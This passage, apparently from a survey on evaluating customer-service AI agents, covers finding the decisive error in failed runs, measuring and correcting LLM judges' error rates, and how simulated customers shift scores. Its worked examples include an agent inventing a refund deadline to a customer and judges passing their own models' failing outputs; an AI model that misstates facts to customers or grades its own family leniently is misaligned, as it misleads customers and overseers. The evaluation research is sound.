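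All four models are small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the conversations come from one company's domain. Much larger models make fewer mistakes on single calls and may recover from them more often, so their gap could be narrower. Whatever the size of the gap, a gain on gold history is a reason to run a closed-loop test, and the scores for messages, tool calls and whole conversations should stay separate.

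### The error that decided the outcome

In a closed-loop run, one mistake can produce several more. Chong and colleagues describe an airline conversation in which the agent made up a total of $2,613, higher than the real cost. The agent never made the booking because of this figure, and three more errors followed. An evaluator who counts four errors may conclude that there are four things to fix when there may be only one.

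Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the error to look for. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistake at step $t$ with a correct action, adjust what follows, and call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)})=0$$

and if there are several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

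Suppose Mei's agent adds up the price differences incorrectly and tells her that the exchange would save 61.64 instead of 41.64. She chooses the exchange, the agent carries it out, and she ends up 12.40 worse off than with the return. The rest of the conversation is unchanged, including the invented deadline for refunds.

| Fault | What happens if the agent avoids it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the order a second time | Mei still chooses the exchange | Harmless |
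| It says the exchange would save 61.64 | She sees that the return is worth more and chooses it | Decisive |
| It promises refunds within three days | She still chooses the exchange | A real fault, but not the cause |
| It carries out the exchange without listing the details | She confirms, because she still believes the wrong amount | A real fault, but not the cause |

The wrong tool call is in the last turn, but the agent only did what Mei had asked. A developer looking only at that call might try to improve the agent's choice of tools, although the error was in its arithmetic. The deadline and the missing confirmation still need fixing, so the report should include them as well as the decisive error.

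The definition is harder to apply when an agent recovers from a mistake. If "adjust what follows" means correcting every later step, then fixing almost any early mistake leads to success, even if the agent had already repaired that mistake itself. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by looking for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. It disagrees with Zhang's labels in at least one case, where a team of agents got past the error Zhang marked by switching from a web browser to a file reader, and failed only later, when it made up a file path.

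Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed trajectories by hand, 39 of them from τ-bench's shop with gpt-4o as the agent. Their method has two steps and suits customer service well:

1. Read the trajectory from the beginning and mark every failure, including those the agent later repairs. Note the step, what happened and why it was wrong.
2. Go through the marked failures and pick the earliest one that the agent never recovered from. Give it one category, such as a misread tool result or a broken instruction.

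The 39 shop conversations contained only 52 failures, or about 1.3 each, so the choice was often easy. The 44 runs by a team of web agents contained 295. The most common category in the shop conversations, with a third of the cases, was missing information that the agent needed at that point. Broken instructions and misread tool results each accounted for about a fifth. Three people independently labelled 30 trajectories from three of the sources, and their agreement was high, with an average κ of 0.89.

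Labels are less certain for more complicated runs. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three experts labelled 184 failures of agent teams and marked between 15% and 30% of their own answers as uncertain, then settled these cases by discussion. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that a run may contain other poor steps besides the one marked as decisive.

### How often programs find it

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could do this work. In 2025, their best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. Identifying the agent is of little use in customer service, where there is usually only one. Even when there are several, identifying the agent is easier than finding the step, because one agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes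 that a program can name the right agent but choose the wrong step.

Newer methods do better by giving the model some structure. Barke and colleagues turn the tools' specifications, the policy and earlier events into rules, check each step against them, and give an LLM judge the list of violations. In one shop conversation, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. A rule that counted the options in the tool result found a different number, which led the judge to the right step.

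*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead traces which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the final answer at step 19 was that the rankings shared five films. The correct answer was six. The table from step 12 contained the missing film, but the second agent left it out at step 16, and step 19 only repeated that result.

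In October 2026, Deng and colleagues compared their method with seven others on two sets of failures, using three recent models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The two sets were the 184 failures in Zhang's Who&When and a sample of 300 text trajectories from its successor, Who&When Pro.

| Exact step found | Who&When | Who&When Pro sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | 14.7–17.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
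| Best of the seven other methods, per model | 39.1–43.5% | 71.7–72.3% |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 48.9–52.7% | 76.3–80.3% |

The newer set seems to be easier because of how its makers built it. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. The labels are reliable because the makers know what they changed. But an inserted error may stand out more than a natural one, and a run that would otherwise have succeeded probably contains fewer other mistakes. The lower figures are the safer guide to a shop's real failures, although Who&When consists of research questions for teams of agents, not customer conversations.

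The models may have done better than the lowest figures suggest. When a model read a whole Who&When log at once, its accuracy rose from at most 17.9% to about 46% if an answer one step away also counted. It seems the model quite often found the right place but miscounted the steps, or placed the error on the neighbouring step. With the same tolerance, the accuracy of Deng's method with GLM-5.2 rose only from 52.7% to 57.1%. Automated scoring should use logs with clearly numbered steps and report accuracy both for exact matches and for answers within one step.

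Finding the step where an error occurred is also easier than explaining the error. On the Who&When Pro sample, the best method named the right type of error in only 41.0% of cases. For now, a program can suggest where a person should start reading, but its totals for each type of error are too unreliable to use for deciding what to fix first.

The program is hardly necessary for a small test set. Barke's annotators averaged 20 minutes on each failed shop conversation, so one person could read all 39 in 13 hours.

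## How far automatic judges can be trusted

People can read a few dozen failed conversations by hand, but a busy shop may have that many in a morning. Most of the finer measures therefore rely on an LLM judge, whose mistakes directly affect the scores. The judge may compare messages with the policy, look for evidence behind claims, rate clarity or decide which subgoals the agent has reached.

### Code, judges and people

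In its testing guidance, Anthropic tells developers to choose the fastest and most reliable grading method, and ranks code-based grading first. Code gives the same verdict on the same conversation every time, and developers can trace its errors to a specific line. It suits any check that depends only on the tool calls and their results.

*NOMOS* (2026) shows how code can settle disagreements between two checks. The first check replayed hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, over every recorded call that changes data. On 160 calls, a second check against the full policy agreed with the first only half the time, no better than chance. Taking another vote wouldn't have helped much. For rules about facts such as the cabin, the booking time or the order status, a program looked up the disputed fact in the recorded tool results.

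An LLM judge is needed when the evidence is in free-form text. People have to decide what the rules mean and how serious each violation is, and they also provide the labels used to check the judge's accuracy. Evaluating Mei's conversation requires the judge, these human decisions, and the labels.

| Question | Who answers it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did the refund go to the right card? | Code | The answer is in one argument of one call |
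| Did the agent open only Mei's records? | Code | The log contains every customer ID |
| Does the policy support "within three days"? | LLM judge | The promise could take countless forms |
| Did Mei accept the details before the return? | Code, then LLM judge | Code finds the return, and the judge reads the messages before it |
| Does "then return the bottle" count as a yes? | People | The rule has to be settled before anyone can apply it |
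| Is a wrong card worse than an invented deadline? | People | The answer depends on what the shop and its customers value |

In the fourth row, the judge has to read only two or three messages and answer one question.

### Planting violations to test the judges

Testing a judge requires conversations in which the right answer is already known, and paying experts to label every turn is expensive. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, April 2026) avoids this expense by planting guideline violations in the conversations. It starts with anonymised guidelines from real contact centres and adds more written by a language model. Some guidelines apply throughout, such as showing empathy. Others describe the steps of a procedure, or apply only under a condition, such as transferring a customer who asks for a human.

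They then built the conversations in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites a guideline so that it conflicts with the original in a way a reader can see in the text. "Offer two options" would not do as a replacement for "offer at most three", because an agent that follows it still obeys the original.
2. The agent answers one turn of an existing conversation under the rewritten guideline. One judge checks that its behaviour really changed, and another checks whether the reply breaks the original guideline. The program keeps the rewritten guideline only if the first judge sees a change and the second one misses the violation. If none qualifies, the model tries again, for up to three rounds.
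3. For each new conversation, the program swaps 30% of the procedure's steps for rewritten ones, and half the time it also swaps one conditional guideline. The agent receives this corrupted version, so it breaks the real rules by following its instructions.
4. A simulated customer steers the conversation towards the corrupted rules. Before each reply, another model selects the guideline that applies. If that guideline is a rewritten one, the turn gets the label "violation".

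The result is 318 conversations: 85 for an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance. They average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. The judge under test reads the conversation and the original guidelines, then names the guideline that governs each agent turn and decides whether the turn violates it.

Let $g_i$ be the correct guideline for turn $i$ and $v_i$ the correct verdict (1 for a violation), and let $\hat g_i$ and $\hat v_i$ be the judge's answers. The three accuracy measures are

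- strict guideline accuracy, the share of compliant turns with $\hat g_i=g_i$ and $\hat v_i=0$;
- violation detection accuracy, the share of violating turns with $\hat v_i=1$, whatever guideline the judge named;
- conversation-level accuracy, the share of conversations with $\hat g_i=g_i$ and $\hat v_i=v_i$ at every turn.

The table gives the lowest and highest result across the three domains.

| Judge | Compliant turns right | Violating turns caught | Whole conversations right |
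|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73–79% | 87–93% | 18–26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the differences between the columns are still useful. GPT-5 was the best on compliant turns but missed around a fifth of the violations. Kimi-K2.5 caught more violations than GPT-5 but made many more mistakes on compliant turns. Gemini 3 Pro was the best general model, but it got everything right in only about half of the conversations.

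The last row is encouraging for anyone who can't afford a large judge. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline examples, with reasoning that GPT-5 wrote after seeing the correct labels. The model went from almost useless to better than GPT-5 on whole conversations in every domain, including the two not in its training data. But the same process produced the training and test conversations, so the model may have learned to recognize planted violations in particular, and a shop would have to test it on its own agent's mistakes.

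### Small errors over many turns

If a judge is right on 95% of turns and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets a whole conversation of 16.6 turns right is

$$0.95^{16.6}\approx 0.43$$

To judge every turn correctly in 90% of such conversations, the judge would need 99.4% accuracy per turn. Shorter conversations are easier to get entirely right, so accuracy on whole conversations is hard to interpret without knowing their length.

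A judge's errors on different turns aren't independent. In healthcare, GPT-5 judged 28% of conversations without an error, while its accuracy on the two kinds of turn would predict about 14% if errors were independent. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the conversations, probably the long ones and those with confusingly similar rules. Evaluators can therefore look for the kinds of conversation that the judge tends to get wrong.

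Some errors matter less than others. Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand and found that in 57% of those on compliant turns, the main fault was naming the wrong guideline. For example, it correctly found no violation in a polite goodbye but attributed the goodbye to the rule about transfers. A shop that only wants to know whether the agent broke a rule can ignore that kind of mistake. On violating turns, however, the same confusion accounted for 70% of the missed violations, because the agent's wrong behaviour resembled another step of the procedure and the judge accepted it as that step.

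In its remaining errors, GPT-5 tended to be too strict on compliant turns. For example, when a customer asked to cancel a policy "effective today", the agent recorded that day's date, as the guideline required, but GPT-5 called the date arbitrary. On violating turns, GPT-5 was too lenient and accepted actions that were only similar to the required one. Telling the judge to be stricter would therefore reduce errors on violating turns but increase them on compliant turns.

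### What planted violations can't tell a shop

The test is harder than judging ordinary customer conversations, because the program kept a rewritten guideline only after a judge had missed the violation it caused. An agent in a live shop also makes obvious mistakes, and a judge would presumably catch more of those.

Violations are also far more common in the benchmark, at about 22% of turns. If a judge catches 81% of violating turns and wrongly flags 5% of compliant ones, 82% of its flags on the benchmark would be correct. In a shop where the agent breaks a rule on 1% of turns, only 14% of the same judge's flags would be correct. A live shop could therefore have fewer missed violations than the benchmark but a much larger share of false alarms among its flags.

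A set of labeled violations that a judge missed can also include replies that don't break the rule. In one airline conversation, a customer reported a damaged wheelchair. The guideline was to transfer such customers to "a human agent or claims workflow", and the agent itself started taking down the claim. The reply was labeled a violation, but GPT-5 judged that starting a claims workflow satisfied the rule, and some readers would agree.

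A human check of 100 airline turns doesn't resolve this. The expert agreed with the pipeline's judge on 95, but they were assessing whether each reply followed the guideline the agent had been given, which may have been a corrupted one. In a separate check, the expert disagreed with 16 of 100 decisions by the judge that labelled whether replies broke the original guideline. Some planted violations are therefore probably mislabelled, and even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

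### High precision and near-chance detection

Two earlier results seem to contradict each other. Cao and colleagues confirmed 124 of the 131 airline successes that their judge had flagged as corrupt, with a rate of about 94% for each of the three agents. Advani tested five judges on detecting false success, and none did much better than chance. Both studies used customer-service tasks from the same family.

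The first figure is the judge's precision, so it doesn't account for violations the judge missed. The published success rates imply about 296 successful airline conversations in total, so nobody reviewed about 165 of them. The judge's sensitivity, the share of violations it caught, depends on how many violations those unreviewed conversations contain.

| Corrupt share of the 165 unflagged successes | Missed | Precision | Sensitivity |
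|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| 20% | 33 | 95% | 79% |
| 40% | 66 | 95% | 65% |

The study's other checks have the same gap. Of 238 reports that an agent had made an unnecessary or forbidden call, a program confirmed 215 by comparing the agent's calls with the reference actions. People confirmed 134 of 150 further verdicts, but these too seem to have been reported errors. The program could easily have also listed extra calls that the judge had not reported.

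Still, Cao's judge was clearly better than guessing. At least 42% of the airline successes (124 of 296) were corrupt, so flagging successes at random might have had a precision of 42% or somewhat more, while the judge's precision was 95%. Advani's best judge was hardly better than chance, with a precision of 58% in a sample where about half the cases were false successes.

Much of this is probably because the judges were asked different questions. Cao's judge looked for specific faults and had the policy and the reference solution, while Advani's judges gave one overall verdict, usually from the conversation alone. Giving Advani's judges the full task specification didn't help, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Confident wording had a large effect on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for conversations with confident closing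 phrases than for conversations with an admission of failure, regardless of the outcome.

The two studies also looked for faults in different conversations, Cao's in those with a flag of 1 and Advani's in those with a flag of 0. A judge could be good at finding invented policy statements but poor at noticing that a refund never happened. Neither result measures how reliable LLM judges are in general, so a shop needs its own reliability figures for each criterion.

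### Checking a judge on both kinds of case

A validation that avoids the gap in Cao's check could go like this:

1. Run the judge on a batch of real conversations and draw random samples from both the flagged and the unflagged ones.
2. Have two people label each conversation separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's.
3. Measure how often the two people agree, then have them settle their differences.
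4. For each criterion, compute the judge's sensitivity and its specificity (the share of clean conversations it passes).
5. Run the judge several times on the same conversations, and again with the criteria in a different order.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the judge checks 1,000 conversations for unsupported refund dates and flags 200. People then label all 200 flagged conversations and 400 of the 800 unflagged ones.

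| | Real violations | Clean | Scaled to the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, 200 labelled | 134 | 66 | 134 and 66 |
| Unflagged, 400 labelled | 19 | 381 | 38 and 762 |

Dividing the raw counts gives a sensitivity of 134/153, or 88%. That is too high, because the sample contains every flagged conversation but only half of the unflagged ones. Each miss in the sample represents two in the batch, so the correct sensitivity is 134/172, or 78%. The specificity is 762/828, or 92%.

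An automatic judge's accuracy should be compared with how often people agree with each other, not with 100%, because a judge can't be expected to match labels that people dispute. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three recent judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with human ratings from seven benchmarks. On a set of whole dialogues, the judges gave exactly the same rating as people in 47% to 57% of cases. A single human rater matched the others in 65% of cases, 8 to 18 points more often than the judges did.

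It is also worth comparing the judges' accuracy with a trivial baseline. On one set of ratings of assistant replies, the three judges were right 39% to 55% of the time, while a program that always gave the same rating would have been right 60%.

Other judges are a poor substitute for the people in step 2. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on every set with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. They also tested Jev, a cheap classifier that returns only probabilities. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors also made those errors. If three judges agree that Mei confirmed the return, they may all have misread the rule in the same way.

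Repeated runs show whether a judge's verdicts are stable. Stability is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct. Im's judge, for example, was very consistent but agreed with the benchmark's flag only slightly more often than a coin flip would. Better instructions mostly make verdicts more stable. According to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), detailed prompts made verdicts much less sensitive to rewording but hardly improved the judges' ability to tell good answers from bad.

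### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the real violation rate from the share of conversations the judge flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this method from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests.

Let $p$ be the real violation rate, $q$ the share of conversations the judge flags, $s$ its sensitivity and $t$ its specificity. The flags consist of the violations it catches and the clean conversations it flags by mistake:

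$$q = p\,s + (1-p)(1-t)$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with $p$ gives $q+t-1=p\,(s+t-1)$, and so

$$p=\frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

Suppose the shop's judge, with $s=0.78$ and $t=0.92$, reads the next month's conversations and flags 20% of them. Then

$$p=\frac{0.20+0.92-1}{0.78+0.92-1}=\frac{0.12}{0.70}\approx 0.17$$

The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In 1,000 conversations, it misses about 38 violations and wrongly flags about 66 clean conversations. At these error rates, the errors would cancel exactly if the violation rate were 27%. The judge overstates rates below that and understates rates above it, which makes agents look more alike than they are. If a new version of the agent cut violations from 30% to 10%, the judge's figure would fall only from 29% to 15%.

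The estimate also needs an interval, since $s$ and $t$ come from a limited number of labels. If people labelled $m_1$ violating and $m_0$ clean conversations, and the judge then read $n$ new ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,t(1-t)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 1,000 new conversations and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval is 17% plus or minus 7.5 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, $t$, because most conversations are clean and a small error in $t$ affects all of them. Splitting the same 200 labels into 150 clean and 50 violating shrinks the margin to 6.8 points. Having the judge read a million conversations would reduce it only to about 6 points, so after a certain point only more human labels help.

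For the batch that people have sampled, the formula isn't needed. The scaled counts in the table already give 172 violations in 1,000 conversations.

### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator, $s+t-1$, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags violating and clean conversations equally often. When J is close to 0, small errors in the measured rates can change the estimate greatly. The estimate can also be negative. If the shop's judge flagged only 5% of conversations, $p$ would be about −4%, which would suggest either chance error in a small sample or a judge that now makes fewer false alarms than it did during validation.

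Comparing two agents carries a less visible risk, because the judge may be more accurate on one than on the other. Suppose both agents break the rule in 17% of conversations, but the second writes longer messages, which the judge wrongly flags more often. The judge's specificity is then 0.92 for the first agent and 0.86 for the second, and it flags 20% of the first agent's conversations and 25% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both figures with $t=0.92$, the estimates are 17% and 24%. The correction widens the gap from 5 points to 7, even though the agents break the rule equally often.

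Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
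| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates made a wrong result much worse, with an interval that would have convinced most readers. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

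PPI++ did best. It starts from one model's share of correct answers in the human-labelled cases, then adjusts this by the difference between the judge's average score on the unlabelled cases and on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, the method gives this adjustment little weight and relies mostly on the human labels. Even so, its estimate of Gemma's lead was three times the actual lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. A large difference rules out using the same error rates for both models, but a small one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind. The safest plan for a shop choosing between two agents is to have people label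 conversations from both. If the judge is nearly useless for one of them, the human labels alone are better evidence.

A judge's error rates can also change when it evaluates only one agent. Sensitivity is an average over the violations in the labelled sample. If the developers fix the obvious ones, the remaining violations will be harder to spot and the old value of $s$ will be too high. The old value also can't be relied on after any change to the policy or to the judge's model.

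### Judges and their own relatives

Judges' error rates differ between agents partly because judges tend to favour models from their own family. This bias is difficult to measure, since a judge may rate those models highly because they are good.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judges favor answers from their own model family. Judges from four older open model families compared pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. The best way to measure the bias is to hold the answers fixed and compare the support they get from their own family's judge with the support they get from the other three. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points in both cases. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The more obvious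 method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, is misleading. It makes Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the weakest.

Judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains a comma or code passes a test. It looked only at outputs that had failed, and compared how often judges passed their own outputs and those of unrelated models. On the coding tests, GPT-5 passed its own failures 20 times as often as other models' failures. It was also the most accurate judge overall, at 97%, so its errors were rare but mostly in its own favor. On medical conversations, where the criteria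 are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that describe something the model should not do were more vulnerable to the bias than positive ones, so it may particularly affect checks of a policy's prohibitions.

Automatic judges don't always favour themselves or related models. In the medical test, Llama 4 Maverick graded its own output more harshly than that of unrelated models. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges, but two of the six marked down models built the same way as themselves. With more recent models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency towards the judge's own family. Because the bias varies, evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

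In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the agent's name removed only about 8% of judges' bias toward their own model family. Judges seem to score text higher when it resembles what they would have written. Having judges from several families vote reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. The simplest precaution is to pick a judge from a family that includes none of the tested agents.

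Cao's study didn't have that protection, because GPT-5 judged all three agents and was also one of them. GPT-5 had the smallest share of corrupt successes. Its lead is large and it also had the highest plain success rate, so it was probably the best of the three anyway. But any leniency towards its own conversations would lead to missed violations, which a check of flagged cases can't find.

### One criterion at a time or all at once

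A judge can score ten criteria in ten separate requests or, more cheaply, in one, but the verdicts may differ. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two modes with the same judge on the same medical conversations. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 88.7% of the criteria, but all verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Each conversation had up to ten criteria, so small differences compounded, as small errors do over turns. Changing the order of the criteria could also reverse a verdict. When only the random seed changed, the judges repeated their verdicts at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain these differences.

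The comparison shows that the modes disagree, but not which is closer to human judgment, and the evidence on that is less clear. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their LLM judges in both modes and reached the same conclusions about accuracy and shared errors. Pombal and colleagues even found slightly more self-preference when judges assessed one criterion at a time.

The traditional worry about scoring several criteria together is the halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges distinguished four criteria about as well as experts and much better than crowd workers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) first found a stronger halo effect in judges than in one group of human raters. When it put judges and people on the same scale for two sets of essays, the result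 reversed, and no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

For a shop, keeping the mode fixed matters more than which mode it chooses. The sensitivity and specificity measured in a validation apply only to the judge model, prompt and ordered list of criteria that were tested. If someone later adds a question about tone to the same request, the verdict on Mei's confirmation may change too, and the old error rates no longer apply. Criteria that can fail a whole conversation, such as the confirmation rule, are worth judging in a separate request, so that later changes to the other criteria can't affect their verdicts.

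## How simulated users change the scores

Even an accurate judge gives a misleading score if the conversation was a poor test of the agent. The simulated user's behaviour determines which of the agent's skills the test measures.

Mei's conversation already has this problem. Her first message gives her name, zip code and order number before the agent asks for them. This is a mistake under the guidelines Barres and colleagues wrote for the simulated users in τ²-bench, because the customer should wait for the agent to ask. The success flag is still valid, but the agent's count of zero avoidable questions means little because it had nothing to ask. An agent that tends to guess which order a customer means would have scored just as well.

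Another problem is that a simulated customer may never object, so the evaluator can't score how the agent handles corrections. For example, the agent might name the wrong card for Mei's refund, and the simulated Mei might just write "ok". Zhou and colleagues found that people push back on an agent's errors, while simulated users tend to change course without objecting.

### One agent, different customers

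*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The 9-point gap between the two Sonnet models is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, although the widest of six possible gaps is more likely to be large by chance than one chosen in advance.

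Other benchmarks may be less sensitive to the choice of user model. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the scores of a GPT-5.5 agent had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across user models, and a manual review found 4 wrong replies among 312. But the agent still scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5.

Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. They picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it had passed in all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the gap was much larger at some levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never passed in simulation, and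 with 39.0% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time.

Part of this mismatch would appear even if people and simulated users behaved identically. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task fails five times in a row about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$), and the task then counts as one it can't do. It will probably do better on the next attempts, whether the customer is real or simulated. Rerunning the simulations on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap comes from selecting tasks the agent had failed five times.

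The selection doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because all groups are compared with the same simulated results. The gap in the table is the average difference from the simulated success rate across difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success | Gap to simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
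| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American dialects was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries were not. The two columns are related, since a group with a success rate well below 50% must also be further from the simulated results. Still, a shop that tests only with simulated users would get more accurate forecasts for some customers than for others.

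The study doesn't show why the agent did worse with some groups. It may have misunderstood their messages, or the participants may have strayed from their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures, but they don't break this figure down by group.

Changing the simulator's prompt gave mixed results. An instruction to use polite phrases sparingly brought the simulation closer to speakers of African American Vernacular English and to Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. Adding a persona to the prompt therefore does not replace testing with people from the group it is meant to represent.

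### Scoring the customer separately

A simulated user can also be checked against its own instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, did this in September for 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven different models as the customer. For each task, a language model wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's instructions, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it. If $c_{i1},\dots,c_{im}$ are the criteria that apply to conversation $i$, the User Fidelity Score is

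$$f_i=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[c_{ij}\text{ passes}],\qquad \text{UFS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i$$

It is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion, whether or not the agent succeeded.

| Customer played by | Agent's success | User Fidelity Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 |
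| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The agent's success rate varied by 15.2 points depending on which model simulated the user, although GPT-5.4-mini alone accounts for half of that range. Neither the agent's success rate nor the model's price reliably indicated how faithful the simulated user was. The agent succeeded more often with Qwen3.6-35B than with Gemma-31B, even though Qwen3.6-35B broke its instructions far more often. Sonnet 4.6 cost about 18 cents per conversation and was less faithful than Gemma-31B, which cost under 2 cents.

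The most common failure was premature disclosure, with 480 cases. In one telecom conversation, the customer opened by giving his name and phone number unasked. Premature disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, and in many comparisons the rate was higher with it. Deviating from the customer's goal was much rarer (134 cases) but lowered success by 51.5 points. A developer who looks only at success rates will therefore notice when customers deviate from their goals but miss premature disclosure.

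The customer committed a violation in 24.4% of the successful conversations. In successful conversations where the customer disclosed too much, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. The difference in tool calls is large relative to a task like Mei's, which needs only five.

In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found violations in 48.1% to 60.6% of successes with ordinary simulators. The share was 33.6% with their own simulator, which keeps the customer's unfinished goals in a list outside the conversation and updates the list before each message. The ordinary simulators were mostly built on smaller models and judged by different criteria.

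Jain and Sandhu's scores are probably somewhat too high. The model that wrote the criteria also graded the conversations, and a separate check of the logs found 54 telecom conversations in which the customer skipped a required action on the phone. Of these, 23 still passed every criterion. Adding the log check would lower the telecom scores by 1 to 7 points without changing the ranking.

### Why one audit found 4% and another 40%

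Published error rates for simulated users range from negligible to alarming, partly because they are shares of different things.

| Audit | Conversations reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, airline | 50 failed ones for each type of simulated user | User caused 2–4% of failures |
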